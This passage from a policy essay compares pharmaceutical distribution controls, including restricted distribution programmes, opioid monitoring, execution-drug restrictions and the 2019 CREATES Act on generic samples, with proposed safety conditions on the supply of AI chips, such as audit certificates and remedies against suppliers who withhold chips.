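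The 2007 law had already forbidden makers to use these programmes to block generics, but a generic company that was refused samples could not enforce the ban. By 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies that could not get samples. Some of the drugs had no government safety programme. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals, run by Martin Shkreli, raised the price of the infection drug Daraprim from $13.50 to $750 a pill. It then restricted distribution by contract to keep samples from generic makers. A federal judge later found these restrictions illegal and banned Shkreli from the industry for life.

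Congress responded in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, which lets a generic developer sue if the maker does not provide enough samples on reasonable commercial terms within 31 days. For a drug with restricted distribution, the FDA must first approve the developer's safety precautions. If the developer wins, the court orders the sale and can make the maker pay up to its full revenue from the drug during the delay. For a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, a 90-day delay could cost the maker almost $250 million. The law also removes the maker's best legitimate reason to refuse, because the maker is not liable if the developer handles the samples carelessly. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to save the government nearly $4 billion over ten years.

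### Which case is closest to AI chips

| | Opioid monitoring | Execution drugs | Restricted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule | Congress and the DEA, later court settlements | The makers | The FDA |
| What the supplier could see | Its own orders, plus resale and prescription data if it looked | The first buyer's name and signed promise | Confirmation that each patient had passed the checks |
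| Who paid | Distributors, and patients who could not get medicine | Makers, slightly, and states that bought substitutes | Makers, doctors and patients, and buyers who waited for generics |
| Substitutes | Other distributors, then heroin and fentanyl | Compounded drugs, other drugs, gas and firing squads | Few legal ones |

Restricted distribution most resembles a safety condition on AI chips when a government sets the standard and suppliers apply it. The condition concerns how the buyer uses the product. Someone other than the manufacturer carries out the test, and the pharmacy only checks that a valid number exists before dispensing the drug. Nvidia could check a lab's audit certificate in much the same way. If Nvidia set the condition alone, the execution drugs would be a better but less encouraging comparison.

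The comparison with thalidomide fails first because AI models are harder to test. A pregnancy test is cheap and quick, and everyone agrees on what it measures, while an evaluator can spend weeks on a model and miss the behaviour that matters. The patient also shares the programme's aim, because she doesn't want her baby harmed. A lab may want safety in general, but it has a commercial reason to want a particular model to pass by a particular date.

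Nvidia also has less bargaining power over its customers than Celgene does. Losing one pharmacy would barely affect Celgene, whereas Nvidia depends heavily on a few large customers. A pharmacy dispenses 28 days of thalidomide at a time, so a patient who fails a check soon runs out, but a lab that fails an audit keeps its chips. Rented computing could work like the monthly prescription if a cloud provider renewed access only while the lab's certificate was valid.

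The dispute over generic samples applies most directly to chips. Nvidia and Google both have their own AI models, so either could withhold chips from a rival lab and cite safety as the reason, as Celgene did with samples. A law that makes suppliers apply safety conditions could borrow the remedy in the CREATES Act. A lab with a valid certificate could sue for supply on ordinary commercial terms, and the supplier would pay for the delay but not for what the lab later did with the chips. The remedy would need to be adjusted for shortages, when a supplier may really have no chips to spare.
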